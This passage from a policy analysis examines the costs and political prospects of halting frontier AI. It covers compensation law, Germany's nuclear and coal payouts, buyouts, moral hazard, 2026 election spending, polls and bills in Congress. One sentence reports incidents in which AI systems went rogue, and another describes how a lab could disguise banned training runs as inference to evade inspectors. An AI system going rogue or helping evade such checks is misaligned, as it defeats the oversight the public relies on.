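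Ordering owners to hand over or destroy their chips would be legally riskier than banning certain uses. In 2018, the Department of Justice told owners of bump stocks, which let semiautomatic rifles fire like machine guns, to surrender or destroy them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that this was not a taking, because federal machine-gun law already limited the owners' rights (Bloomberg Law, *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim*, 2021).

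In June 2026, after the Supreme Court had struck down the bump stock ban, a lower federal court let owners continue a lawsuit over 85,000 of the devices. It also let the manufacturer seek compensation for its patents, according to Inverse Condemnation's *CFC Govt Ordering Destruction of Bump Stocks Could Be a Physical Taking* (2026). The ruling only lets the claims proceed. The United States has no law like the machine-gun law restricting who may own AI chips, so chip owners would probably have a stronger case than the owners who lost in 2021.

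Labs might also claim compensation if a full shutdown forced them to delete their models. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that labs protect the numbers that make up a model as trade secrets, because copyright and patents mostly don't cover them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. Musser focuses on laws that make companies publish secrets, but an order to delete a model would destroy its value more completely than disclosure would.

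He also describes a case in which a court blocked an entire Massachusetts tobacco law, partly because the state had given companies no way to claim compensation. A law halting frontier AI development is therefore less likely to fail in court if it sends owners to an arbitrator to settle what their property was worth.

When the government has to pay for property it takes, American courts normally award the property's market value, but not the future profits of the business that used it. Compensation for seized chips could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it wouldn't cover the trillions that shareholders had lost on the stock market.

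### Claims by foreign investors

Investment treaties give some foreign owners another way to seek compensation, by letting them bring claims against the host country's government before arbitrators instead of national courts. The arbitrators can award compensation if the government expropriates an investment, does something with the same effect, or treats the investor unfairly. Unlike American courts in most takings cases, they sometimes include lost future profits in the award.

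Recent American treaties give governments more freedom to regulate. The US trade agreement with South Korea, for example, protects nondiscriminatory safety rules from expropriation claims except in rare cases, such as when a measure is extremely severe. A training cap would probably be protected, but a full shutdown that made a Korean company's American data center nearly worthless might fall under the exception. An American hyperscaler could make the same claim against South Korea over a similar shutdown there.

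The United States has faced a large claim of this kind before. The Canadian company TC Energy sought $15 billion after President Biden canceled the permit for its Keystone XL pipeline in 2021. Arbitrators dismissed the case in 2024 because the old trade agreement no longer covered it, without deciding whether the cancellation was unfair. Countries that signed a treaty to halt AI could avoid such disputes by agreeing to bar investor claims over measures the treaty requires.

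### What Germany paid to close nuclear plants

Germany has closed one lawful industry, nuclear power, and is phasing out another, coal power. Its experience shows how far compensation can fall short of what owners want. In 2002, it decided to phase out nuclear power and capped the electricity each plant could still produce. In December 2010, a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan three months later, Germany canceled the extension and set fixed closing dates.

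The plants' owners sued, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law on December 6, 2016. It held that closing the plants was not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else acquired them (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). The court also accepted that lawmakers could respond to a change in public awareness of the risk, even though Fukushima revealed no new danger in German plants.

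The government didn't have to pay for canceling the 12-year extension itself, because politicians had granted it as a matter of policy and the companies had not had time to adapt to it. But the court required a remedy for two narrower losses. The first was that two companies could no longer produce all the electricity the 2002 law had promised them. The second was on investments some owners had made in their plants between December 8, 2010, and March 16, 2011, because they trusted the extension.

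A 2018 German law offered companies up to €1 billion in compensation for the nuclear phaseout, but a court found this inadequate in 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. In March 2021 the government settled with all four companies for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, received €1,425 million, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

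Most of the settlement compensated for lost electricity at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. Vattenfall had earlier agreed to sell some of its allowance to E.ON's nuclear subsidiary for €27.83 per megawatt-hour, but complained that it had little choice of buyer. Only €142.5 million of the settlement was for investments made before Fukushima.

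Vattenfall had also brought an investment treaty claim in 2012, reportedly for €4.7 billion. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Vattenfall agreed to drop the case as part of the settlement, so the arbitrators never decided what Germany owed.

The companies' claims had once totaled about €19 billion, according to a German newspaper report cited by Clean Energy Wire. The companies received about 13 cents for each euro claimed. The share of their true loss that they recovered may have been higher, since companies have an incentive to claim as much as possible in a lawsuit. But the court had also ruled that compensation need not equal the full value lost, as BMU's *Bericht zu TOP 14 für die 109. Sitzung des AfU* (2021) notes.

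### What Germany paid to close coal plants

A law of August 2020 requires all German coal plants to close by 2038. Plants that burn hard coal could bid in auctions for payments to close early, and those still open from 2027 face closure without compensation. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, owned 90% of the plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. With so little competition, the government negotiated with them instead of holding an auction.

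| What closes | Payment | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | €2.43 billion | €33.22 per megawatt-hour for most of the lost output; 13% of reported claims |
| RWE's lignite plants | €2.6 billion | About 77% of one estimate of lost profits |
| LEAG's lignite plants | Up to €1.75 billion | Lost profits to be calculated when each plant closes |
| Hard coal plants, first five auctions | €627-729 million | €63-73 per kilowatt of capacity |

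The hard coal figures come from *Kosten für die Stilllegung von Kohlekraftwerken im Jahr 2021* (2023) by Green Planet Energy, a green energy supplier critical of the payments. The supplier estimates that lignite closures cost €438-620 per kilowatt, depending on the phase. Even if the €4.35 billion for RWE and LEAG covers all 17 gigawatts of lignite plants, it comes to about €250 per kilowatt, more than three times the hard coal figure. Competition and the threat of unpaid closure probably kept bids low in the hard coal auctions, but lignite plants were also cheap to run, and the payments to their owners cover some costs of closing mines.

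RWE's 77% could change a great deal if its lost profits were estimated over a different period or with different electricity prices. The compensation will be paid over ten years, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) puts its present value at €1.7 billion, compared with estimated lost profits of €2.2 billion. The German government had first assumed that the plants could have run for another 48 to 70 years, which the Commission doubted. The new estimate counts lost profits only until the end of 2026, and for some plants it uses electricity prices from the energy crisis of late 2022.

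RWE later agreed to close three of its newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money. In return, it could run two older units for another 15 months while electricity prices were high. Some AI companies might also value extra time to use their equipment as much as a cash payment.

The payments to LEAG also help its workers by covering the gap between an employee's current income and later pension or pay from a new job, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. Nordot's *EU green-lights German government compensation for coal phase-out* reports that about €1.2 billion is for restoring mines and related costs. Separately, Germany promised the coal regions up to €40 billion by 2038 for projects such as railways, research centers and new businesses, about nine times what it promised RWE and LEAG.

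An AI halt would differ from Germany's coal phase-out in several ways. Thirteen of RWE's 16 coal units opened in the 1960s and 1970s and had long since paid for themselves, while most AI chips are less than two years old. Officials could estimate lost coal profits from market prices because companies can sell German electricity up to three years in advance, but there are no comparable prices for AI models that don't exist yet. The coal law also allowed 18 years before the final closing date, which is three times the expected life of an AI server. Giving AI companies that long would strand almost none of today's chips, but it would also let frontier development continue for up to 18 years.

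Germany's nuclear settlement and its promises to RWE and LEAG total less than €7 billion, while the world's AI assets are worth more than 150 times as much.

### Notice, phasing and an exemption for inference

Because chips wear out quickly, even a short delay can reduce their owners' losses. In the campus example, a training cap that lowers rents by 40% costs the owner $9.6 billion if it takes effect immediately. One year's notice reduces the loss to about $6.8 billion, and two years' notice reduces it to $4.3 billion, because the chips earn full rent in the meantime. Notice would also let builders finish some sites and avoid starting others. Under National Prohibition in the United States, brewers had a year between ratification of the constitutional amendment in January 1919 and the start of the ban, but they received no compensation.

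But labs would probably use the time to train the biggest models they could. The MIRI draft leaves existing models legal, so a lab that finished one just before the deadline would own a model its rivals could no longer build. In 120 days, a data center with 100,000 H100s could do about 1,000 times the computing MIRI's cap allows. This objection is very hard to answer if lawmakers believe the next generation of models could be catastrophic.

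A law could prevent a rush to train larger models before the limit takes effect by immediately banning any training run larger than those already completed, and giving notice only for a lower limit that applies later. It could also deny legal status to models finished after the announcement. Labs would gain less from the notice period under either rule, but chip owners could still earn money from smaller training runs during the transition.

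Lawmakers could also lower the cap in stages, perhaps from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 after a year and 10^24 after two. Fewer chips would move to inference at the same time, giving demand for inference time to catch up. But labs keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a limit that looked strict at first might not stay strict. Companies might also keep building because they expected a later government to cancel the next stage. The owners of Germany's nuclear plants had reason to expect such a reversal in 2010, when a new government extended the plants' lives.

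Exempting inference would save owners more than any of these delays. It would reduce the loss on the hypothetical campus from $21.6 billion to $9.6 billion without costing taxpayers anything. But inference is not always easy to distinguish from training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones. Making the attempts is inference, so a lab could disguise part of a forbidden training run as ordinary use. Inspectors would need to check what the chips were doing, and under the MIRI draft, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify.

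### Buying chips and data centers

Ramzanali proposes that the government buy data centers cheaply after a market crash and turn them into a public cloud. Congress would let the federally funded centers that run public computers, mainly the national laboratories, buy data centers from bankrupt owners. The National Science Foundation already runs a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing. Ramzanali doesn't discuss a legal halt, but the plan could work under a training cap because researchers could use the chips for existing models and scientific computing.

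The less the government paid for AI servers, the more their owners would lose. If it bought a tenth of the world's AI servers at 40% below their recorded value, it would pay about $48 billion, more than five times the National Science Foundation's yearly budget, and the owners would still lose $32 billion. Paying more would help the owners at taxpayers' expense. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to bid up prices by accident. The government might also buy data centers that nobody turns out to need.

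A treaty would have to cover these public data centers too. Government ownership could make the chips easier to inspect, but a government might be tempted to use them for a secret training program.

Under a full shutdown, a buyout would pay owners to give up chips that nobody could use. The government could limit the cost by holding auctions like Germany's for hard coal. It would announce how much computing power it wanted to retire each year, buy from the lowest bidders, and set a date after which owners got nothing. This should work best with the many small cloud companies. The biggest hyperscalers own so much of the hardware that the government might have to negotiate with them, as Germany did with the owners of its lignite plants. Some of the low bids would come from owners who were about to scrap their chips anyway.

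### Lending and support for workers

A central bank can stop a panic by lending to sound institutions that have temporarily run out of cash. If a hedge fund's forced sales froze the bond market, for example, the Federal Reserve could lend against good bonds until private buyers returned. But a loan can't restore the value of a neocloud's chips. Since 2010, US law has barred the Fed from making emergency loans to insolvent borrowers or designing a program to rescue a single company.

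Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI companies or the financial firms that lose money on them. If the government does help, he wants the public to get something in return, such as shares. The government can demand this more easily from one company than from a whole market. When the Fed supports bond prices, it helps everyone who owns those bonds, including investors who made reckless loans to AI companies.

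Helping construction workers would be much cheaper than compensating chip owners. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. The electrician in the earlier example earned $90,000 a year instead of $120,000 for two years, so insurance that covered half the difference would pay $30,000 in total. Paying that amount to 200,000 workers would cost $6 billion. Unemployment benefits could cover some of the months without work.

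Retraining is less useful for electricians, who already have skills that other builders want. It might help factory workers whose plants closed, but only if employers nearby were hiring. If a stock market crash caused most of the job losses, many of the unemployed would be shop and restaurant workers, and a program limited to the AI industry would miss them. Ramzanali instead proposes broader unemployment insurance and a public jobs program modeled on the New Deal. Counties that lost tax revenue from data centers could receive grants that shrank over several years, giving them time to adjust their budgets.

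### How promised compensation can encourage overbuilding

A company that expects the government to cover its losses has less reason to be careful. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million and will be worth $115 million if there is no halt but only $60 million if there is one. If the chance of a halt is 30%, the cluster is worth $98.5 million on average, and a sensible company won't buy it. If the government promises to make up any drop in value below the purchase price, the average rises to $110.5 million. The company now buys the cluster, and taxpayers take on an expected cost of $12 million.

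Promising to compensate AI companies for a halt could encourage them to overinvest, a problem economists call moral hazard. Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984 that landowners may invest too much in their land if they expect full compensation when the government takes it. The effect could be large in AI, and some companies may already hope for public help. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the federal government might guarantee financing for chips and data centers. The company backed away from the remark, and the White House rejected the idea.

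If a government can ban something without paying its owners any compensation, it may give too little weight to their losses. Companies might also avoid investing in useful technologies that a later government could ban.

The government could reduce the moral hazard by limiting compensation to assets bought before a cutoff date, as the German court did with investments made before the nuclear moratorium of March 2011. Lawmakers would have to announce a date that had already passed, or companies would hurry to buy assets before it. The government could also pay only part of the loss, so that owners still had a reason to be cautious.

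Another option is to make AI companies pay for their own protection, much as American banks pay for deposit insurance. In the example above, a fair premium would be $12 million. That would bring the cluster's average value back down to $98.5 million, so the company would not buy it. But someone would have to estimate the chance of a halt to set the premium. If the estimate was too low, the insurance would still encourage companies to build too much, and the fund could run out of money when they all made claims at once.

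## How the costs affect the political chances of a ban

Whether a ban can pass depends less on its total cost than on who would bear it and how well they are organized. In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, the combined value of AI companies is still down about $12.5 trillion one year after the pause begins, so their owners would have a strong reason to fight it. Far more people might gain from a halt, but most of them have less at stake and no organization representing them.

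### Why small groups often win

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard reason to expect the companies to win. A company that would lose $100 billion from a ban can sensibly spend $50 million fighting it, even if the money lowers the chance of a ban by only 0.05 percentage points. A household that would gain $1,000 from the ban should spend $100 supporting it only if that raises the chance by ten points, which a $100 donation could not do. The household would also get the benefit without donating, so it is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

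Companies free ride too. Leading the Future is the biggest campaign group that favors light regulation of AI. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that four people gave it $75 million: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Chipmakers left most of the group's funding to others, even though they would lose more from a halt than almost anyone.

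The industry's side also spent very little compared with what it could lose. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that its groups had spent $27.9 million on the 2026 congressional races by November 6. If a pause would cost AI shareholders $12.5 trillion, that spending would only need to lower the chance of a pause by about two in a million to pay for itself. The figure excludes what companies spend on lobbying. Still, they must have seen little danger of a pause or doubted that more campaign money would help.

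Olson's argument describes a tendency, and rich industries sometimes lose. Alcohol taxes supplied about 30% of US federal revenue in 1910, and brewers had money and a clear interest in staying legal. The Anti-Saloon League beat them within a decade. It organized voters through churches, which already brought people together every week, and asked them to judge politicians on alcohol alone. The federal income tax of 1913 also helped, because it made the government less dependent on alcohol revenue.

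### Owners on both sides

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale argue that free riding explains too little of climate politics, which they describe as a contest between owners of different assets. Climate policy lowers the value of oil fields and coal plants, while a lack of policy lowers the value of coastal homes and fisheries. As the climate and the laws change, some owners get poorer and lose political influence. Colgan, Green and Hale call this politics "existential" because some people could lose their whole livelihood, and those people will fight much harder than the average cost of a policy would suggest.

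A similar contest over AI might look like this:

| Group | What a halt would do to it | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and neoclouds | Cut orders or rents | Strongly against |
| AI labs | Remove the profit expected from future models | Divided, since some leaders want a joint slowdown |
| Hyperscalers | Slow their growth but save them a lot of spending | Could go either way |
| Data center builders and counties that tax the sites | Cut jobs and revenue, mainly under a construction freeze | Against a freeze, less concerned about a training cap |
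| Workers whose jobs better models could do | Protect their earning power for longer | For, if they organize |
| Software companies that AI might replace | Give them time to catch up | Quietly for |
| People living near planned sites | Spare them noise and higher power bills under a freeze | For limits on building |

Many people belong to several of these groups. An accountant might have a job that AI threatens and a retirement account full of AI shares. The job is probably worth more to her, and she can't reduce her risk by selling part of it, as she can with shares. Colgan, Green and Hale's argument implies that workers like her could become determined supporters of a halt. But most of them still have their jobs, and people rarely organize to prevent a loss that hasn't happened yet.

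The comparison with climate change does not hold for the danger that worries MIRI most, which is that superhuman AI kills everyone. People whose houses flood can campaign for stricter climate policy afterwards, but no one would survive to campaign for a ban on AI. The push for a ban therefore has to come from fear, or from smaller harms such as accidents, cyberattacks and layoffs. Some of these harms have already happened. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) attributes part of the public backlash to incidents earlier in the year in which AI systems went rogue.

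### Does every new data center make a ban harder?

Supporters of a halt often worry they are running out of time, because each new data center adds owners, lenders, workers and taxpayers who would lose from a ban. By the earlier estimate, delaying a ban from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 would put about $700 billion more at risk.

Chips wear out too quickly for this to continue indefinitely unless spending keeps rising. If companies spend the same amount every year and their equipment loses value evenly, the average item is half worn out, so:

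recorded value = yearly spending × average life ÷ 2

If companies invest $1 trillion a year, the undepreciated value of their assets levels off at $3.5 trillion if the assets last seven years and $1.5 trillion if they last three. A coal plant can run for 50 years, so its owner has decades of income to defend. An AI company that expects to replace its chips soon has less reason to fight a law that takes effect in three years.

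But short-lived chips don't make Nvidia less opposed, because its future income depends on customers replacing them. The more often they do, the more Nvidia would lose from a construction freeze. The same goes for TSMC and for the banks that earn fees on each new round of borrowing. Counting only what has already been built therefore understates the opposition.

A market crash might make a ban easier to pass, because shareholders who had already lost half their money would have less to defend and bankrupt neoclouds couldn't pay lobbyists. But a crash could also make politicians more cautious, since few would want to close construction sites if unemployment were rising. Voters might also decide that AI had been overhyped and stop worrying about it. President Trump blamed the November 2026 crash on the Democrats' election victory, which suggests how opponents of a halt would use falling share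 prices.

Hyperscalers could even profit from a halt if it applied to all of them. The table shows one company's yearly profit in a hypothetical example where two companies each decide whether to spend heavily on new data centers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | $40 billion | $15 billion |
| Company builds | $50 billion | $25 billion |

Each company earns more by building, whatever its rival does. But if both build, each earns $25 billion instead of the $40 billion it could have had. MacCarthy and Klaus see this prisoner's dilemma among the AI labs. They cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who says the backlash against data centers "might save them from themselves". Luria similarly described the race to Roytburg in September as an all-or-nothing game in which either everybody races ahead or everybody agrees to slow down.

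A company that expects to win the race won't see it this way. Hyperscalers also own stakes in labs and design their own chips, so a halt would cost them something even if they saved on construction. None of the four biggest has campaigned for a binding halt. They might oppose a ban less strongly than Nvidia would, but that would still be far from supporting one.

The local votes of November 2026 count against a simple version of the lock-in argument. Ohio already had more than 200 data centers, and it held 21 of the 41 ballot measures about them (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The industry's presence in the state seems to have created opponents at least as fast as supporters. That is plausible because a finished data center employs few people, while its noise and demand for electricity affect everyone nearby.

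Votes in Congress could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare members whose districts recently gained a large data center with similar members whose districts narrowly missed out on one. If the first group became less willing to vote for limits on AI training, the lock-in argument would be much stronger. Simply comparing districts with and without data centers wouldn't be enough, because companies choose places where politicians already welcome them. Researchers could also study whether hyperscalers and chipmakers lobby for different things once a strict bill has a real chance of passing, and whether support for limits rises or falls after a crash.

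### What campaign money bought in 2026

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It wants a national AI law that overrides state laws. Its main opponent, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

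| | Groups favoring light regulation | Groups favoring AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Spent by November 6, 2026 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| New York's 12th District primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |
| Result there | Bores lost | Bores lost |
| General election | Lost their biggest competitive race | Two groups defeated all 11 of their targets |

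Other counts differ somewhat. Sataua puts the total for AI super PACs on both sides at $79 million, spread over 68 seats. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports $48 million from safety groups and individual donors by mid-October. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure, but most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry.

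The money spent on the fight over Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, achieved little for either side. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had helped elect a candidate whose policy was much the same as that of the opponent it kept out of Congress.

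After that, the industry mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future and an allied data center group did spend $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

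Leading the Future was also losing donors. Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected. By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim and Irwin report that the group spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, and they see this as far from its original purpose.

Party explains the results of these races better than AI money does. Among the safety groups, Tomorrow Together won all six of its races and the five candidates that Guardrails Alliance targeted all lost, but Democrats were winning almost everywhere. Public First also backed some Republicans, who did badly. It spent $857,000 on Scott Singer in Florida, for example, and he lost by five points. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost.

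Win rates can also mislead when a super PAC mostly backs candidates who are already likely to win. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, backed the winner in about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election.

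Campaign money can still influence politicians by frightening them, even if it changes few votes. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates on the safety side, told Curi he gave because he feared a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless" group would silence them. That threat is weaker after 2026. But the safety groups were mostly asking for testing, transparency and liability, and one of their main backers, Anthropic, is a frontier lab. If a bill threatened to stop Anthropic from training its next model, donors might no longer split between the two sides in the same way.

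Few candidates went as far as proposing a ban. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself. He won, although a conservative AI group spent just over $1 million on his opponent. One victory in a good year for Democrats shows only that a candidate can support a ban and still win.

### Data centers on the ballot

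Voters were far more direct about data centers, siding against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

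New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on building data centers in July 2026 (Quaglione 2026, *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers*). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. In September, Abbott had himself told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data center permits. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas site under construction, is meant to reach 6.4 gigawatts and mostly serve Anthropic. At $50-60 billion per gigawatt, finishing it would cost more than $300 billion. Goldman Sachs estimates that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American capacity.

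Quaglione says local opposition has led to the cancellation of at least $85 billion of data center projects over three years. He thinks the opposition is a mistake, because people notice the costs of building something but not the costs of going without it. He compares data centers to energy security and rare-earth mining, where he believes the United States saved money for years and then became dependent on others. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* reports warnings from Wall Street analysts that the backlash could reduce AI investment and slow growth.

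Many people who voted against data centers probably expected lower taxes and electricity bills as a result. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that a Texas tax break for data centers will cost the state close to $3.3 billion, and quotes an organizer who says rural Texans resented seeing their schools close while data centers got billions. The votes are good evidence that promises of local investment no longer always persuade voters. However, they are only weak evidence that voters would accept a large national cost, such as smaller retirement accounts, to stop frontier AI.

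### What polls ask about AI

Opposing a data center is also different from supporting a ban on more capable models. The objections Trapnell lists are to water use, electricity demand, land and noise. A company can meet them by building somewhere else, perhaps abroad, and training the same model there, which would do little to address fears of superintelligence. A training cap would leave existing data centers running and allow new ones, so someone who mainly wanted less noise would get almost nothing from it.

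Pollsters have asked about several of these things separately:

| Question | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Would you oppose a new data center in your community? | 76% would | NBC exit poll, November 2026 |
| Do you favor a temporary ban on new data centers? | 71% of Ohioans do | Bowling Green State University, October 2026 |
| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% say at least moderate | Politico, September 2026 |
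| Should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64% say not until it is proved safe, or never | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
| Do you support a six-month pause on some AI development? | 69% do | YouGov, April 2023 |

The Future of Life Institute organized the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so it had an interest in the result of its poll. The poll's 64% also combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe. YouGov asked about a pause soon after an open letter from technology leaders called for one, long before data centers became a national issue. Both results suggest that a large majority likes the idea of stopping or slowing frontier AI, but neither question was about a training cap that might last for decades.

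These two polls also did not mention what a ban would cost. People often support a policy until they hear what it would cost them. A better survey would randomly divide respondents into three groups, tell each group that a ban would reduce the average retirement account by a different amount (0%, 5% or 20%), and compare their answers. It could also vary whether respondents were told that China would join. If more than half of the group told 20% supported a ban, the economic argument against it would be politically much weaker than it looks.

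It is also hard to know how many people would base their vote on the issue. In the NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in how they voted for Congress. But *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people cited other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures.

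David Krueger gives the public mood more weight in his essay *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. He could be right that some people vote against data centers because that is the only vote on AI they get. The polls can't show how many, since few pollsters ask the same people about both data centers and AI.

### Why it costs more to stop alone

If the United States capped training alone, its AI companies would lose customers as well as future models. If they earned $100 billion a year and a fifth of their customers switched to better foreign models after two years, they would lose $20 billion a year on top of the cap's other costs. Under a joint cap with other countries, customers would have no better model to switch to. A joint cap would also do more for safety, so a country acting alone would lose more money for a smaller safety benefit.

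Trump's main argument against slowing down is that it would benefit China. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when lab leaders called for a slowdown in September, Trump said that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Roytburg reports that Z.AI, one of China's top labs, raised another $5 billion on the weekend of the slowdown call.

Suppliers would prefer a halt by the United States alone to a joint one. If the United States stopped alone, TSMC and the Korean memory makers could sell more to labs elsewhere, as far as export controls allowed. A joint construction freeze would take away those customers too. Taiwan and South Korea would lose a far larger share of their national income than the United States would, so they might resist a treaty harder than they would resist an American law. The Netherlands has similar concerns about ASML.

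The Netherlands and Japan have given way to American pressure before. In 2023, they agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, even though their companies lost business. Countries with little AI industry, including most in Europe, have much less to lose and should be easier to persuade. Their support would help in negotiations, but a treaty can't work without the countries that own the chips and factories.

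China has reasons both to oppose a cap and to support one. AI accounts for a large share of its recent growth, and its best models are some months behind the American ones. A cap that let everyone keep existing models would preserve that American lead, which China might refuse to accept. But American companies own much more computing power, so they would give up more if nobody could use it for training. If the Chinese government expected to fall further behind, it might welcome a cap.

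Domestic opposition would probably matter less in China. In 2021, the government ordered tutoring companies that taught school subjects to become nonprofits, and the largest ones lost around 90% of their market value within months. A government willing to impose such losses on its own investors could do the same with AI companies. The bigger obstacles to a ban are what China would want in return and whether it would trust the United States to comply.

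The companies also have ways to influence diplomacy. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to attend Trump's state dinner for President Xi Jinping in September 2026.

### Can the labs agree to stop?

If each company builds mainly because its rivals do, they might agree to stop, but American antitrust law makes this risky. An agreement among competitors to limit what they produce is usually illegal, and customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses.

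On September 18, 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had effectively made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

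The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to something. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough by itself. Several executives praising the same essay is even weaker evidence, especially since no lab announced that it would stop training. If the labs did sign an agreement, a good motive might not be a legal defense. In 1978, the Court rejected engineers' argument that they had banned competitive bidding to keep buildings safe, saying that Congress, not the engineers, had to decide whether competition was too dangerous.

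Companies are much safer asking for a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even when the companies want a law that reduces competition. Obeying a government ban would not be an illegal agreement either. The lawsuit therefore gives labs that want to slow down together another reason to ask Congress to require it. A formal antitrust exemption looks less likely. Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

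The prospect of triple damages in the case also gives lawyers a reason to organize chatbot users, even though they are the kind of scattered group Olson expected to stay unorganized. Each user would lose only a little from slower progress.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major plans to regulate frontier AI, in addition to the Sanders and Casar bill. Transformer's roundup, *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes them.

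| Proposal | Main requirement | Most likely stranded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | The money spent training a rejected model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability, and possible limits on how fast AI improves | Some training capacity, if the limits are strict |

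All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would ban frontier AI, but the SAFE AI Act comes closest because its limits on improvement could work like a training cap. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, giving chip owners time to earn back some of their money.

Transformer describes no provision in any of the three bills that would compensate owners, buy their equipment or help workers who lost their jobs. That makes sense for bills meant to regulate an industry that keeps growing. But if a regulator used these powers to stop training altogether, private contracts and the courts would determine who bore the losses. A sponsor who wanted a halt could add a buyout or support for workers to win over some opponents, but nobody seems to be bargaining over this yet.

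Supporters of a ban are closer to having the votes in Congress than they were before the election. The morning after it, Hashim wrote that Democrats could end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A formal treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it.

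*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), however, predicts that the party will fracture because it won with many different kinds of candidates and little consensus on AI. Cost could be one cause of the split. A senator from a state with a half-built data center campus may vote for safety tests but refuse to stop construction.

States might act sooner. California has proposed independent monitors in AI labs and emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A state acting alone has the same problem as a country acting alone, but the problem is worse because companies can move across a state border much more easily.

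### How hard the losers would push back

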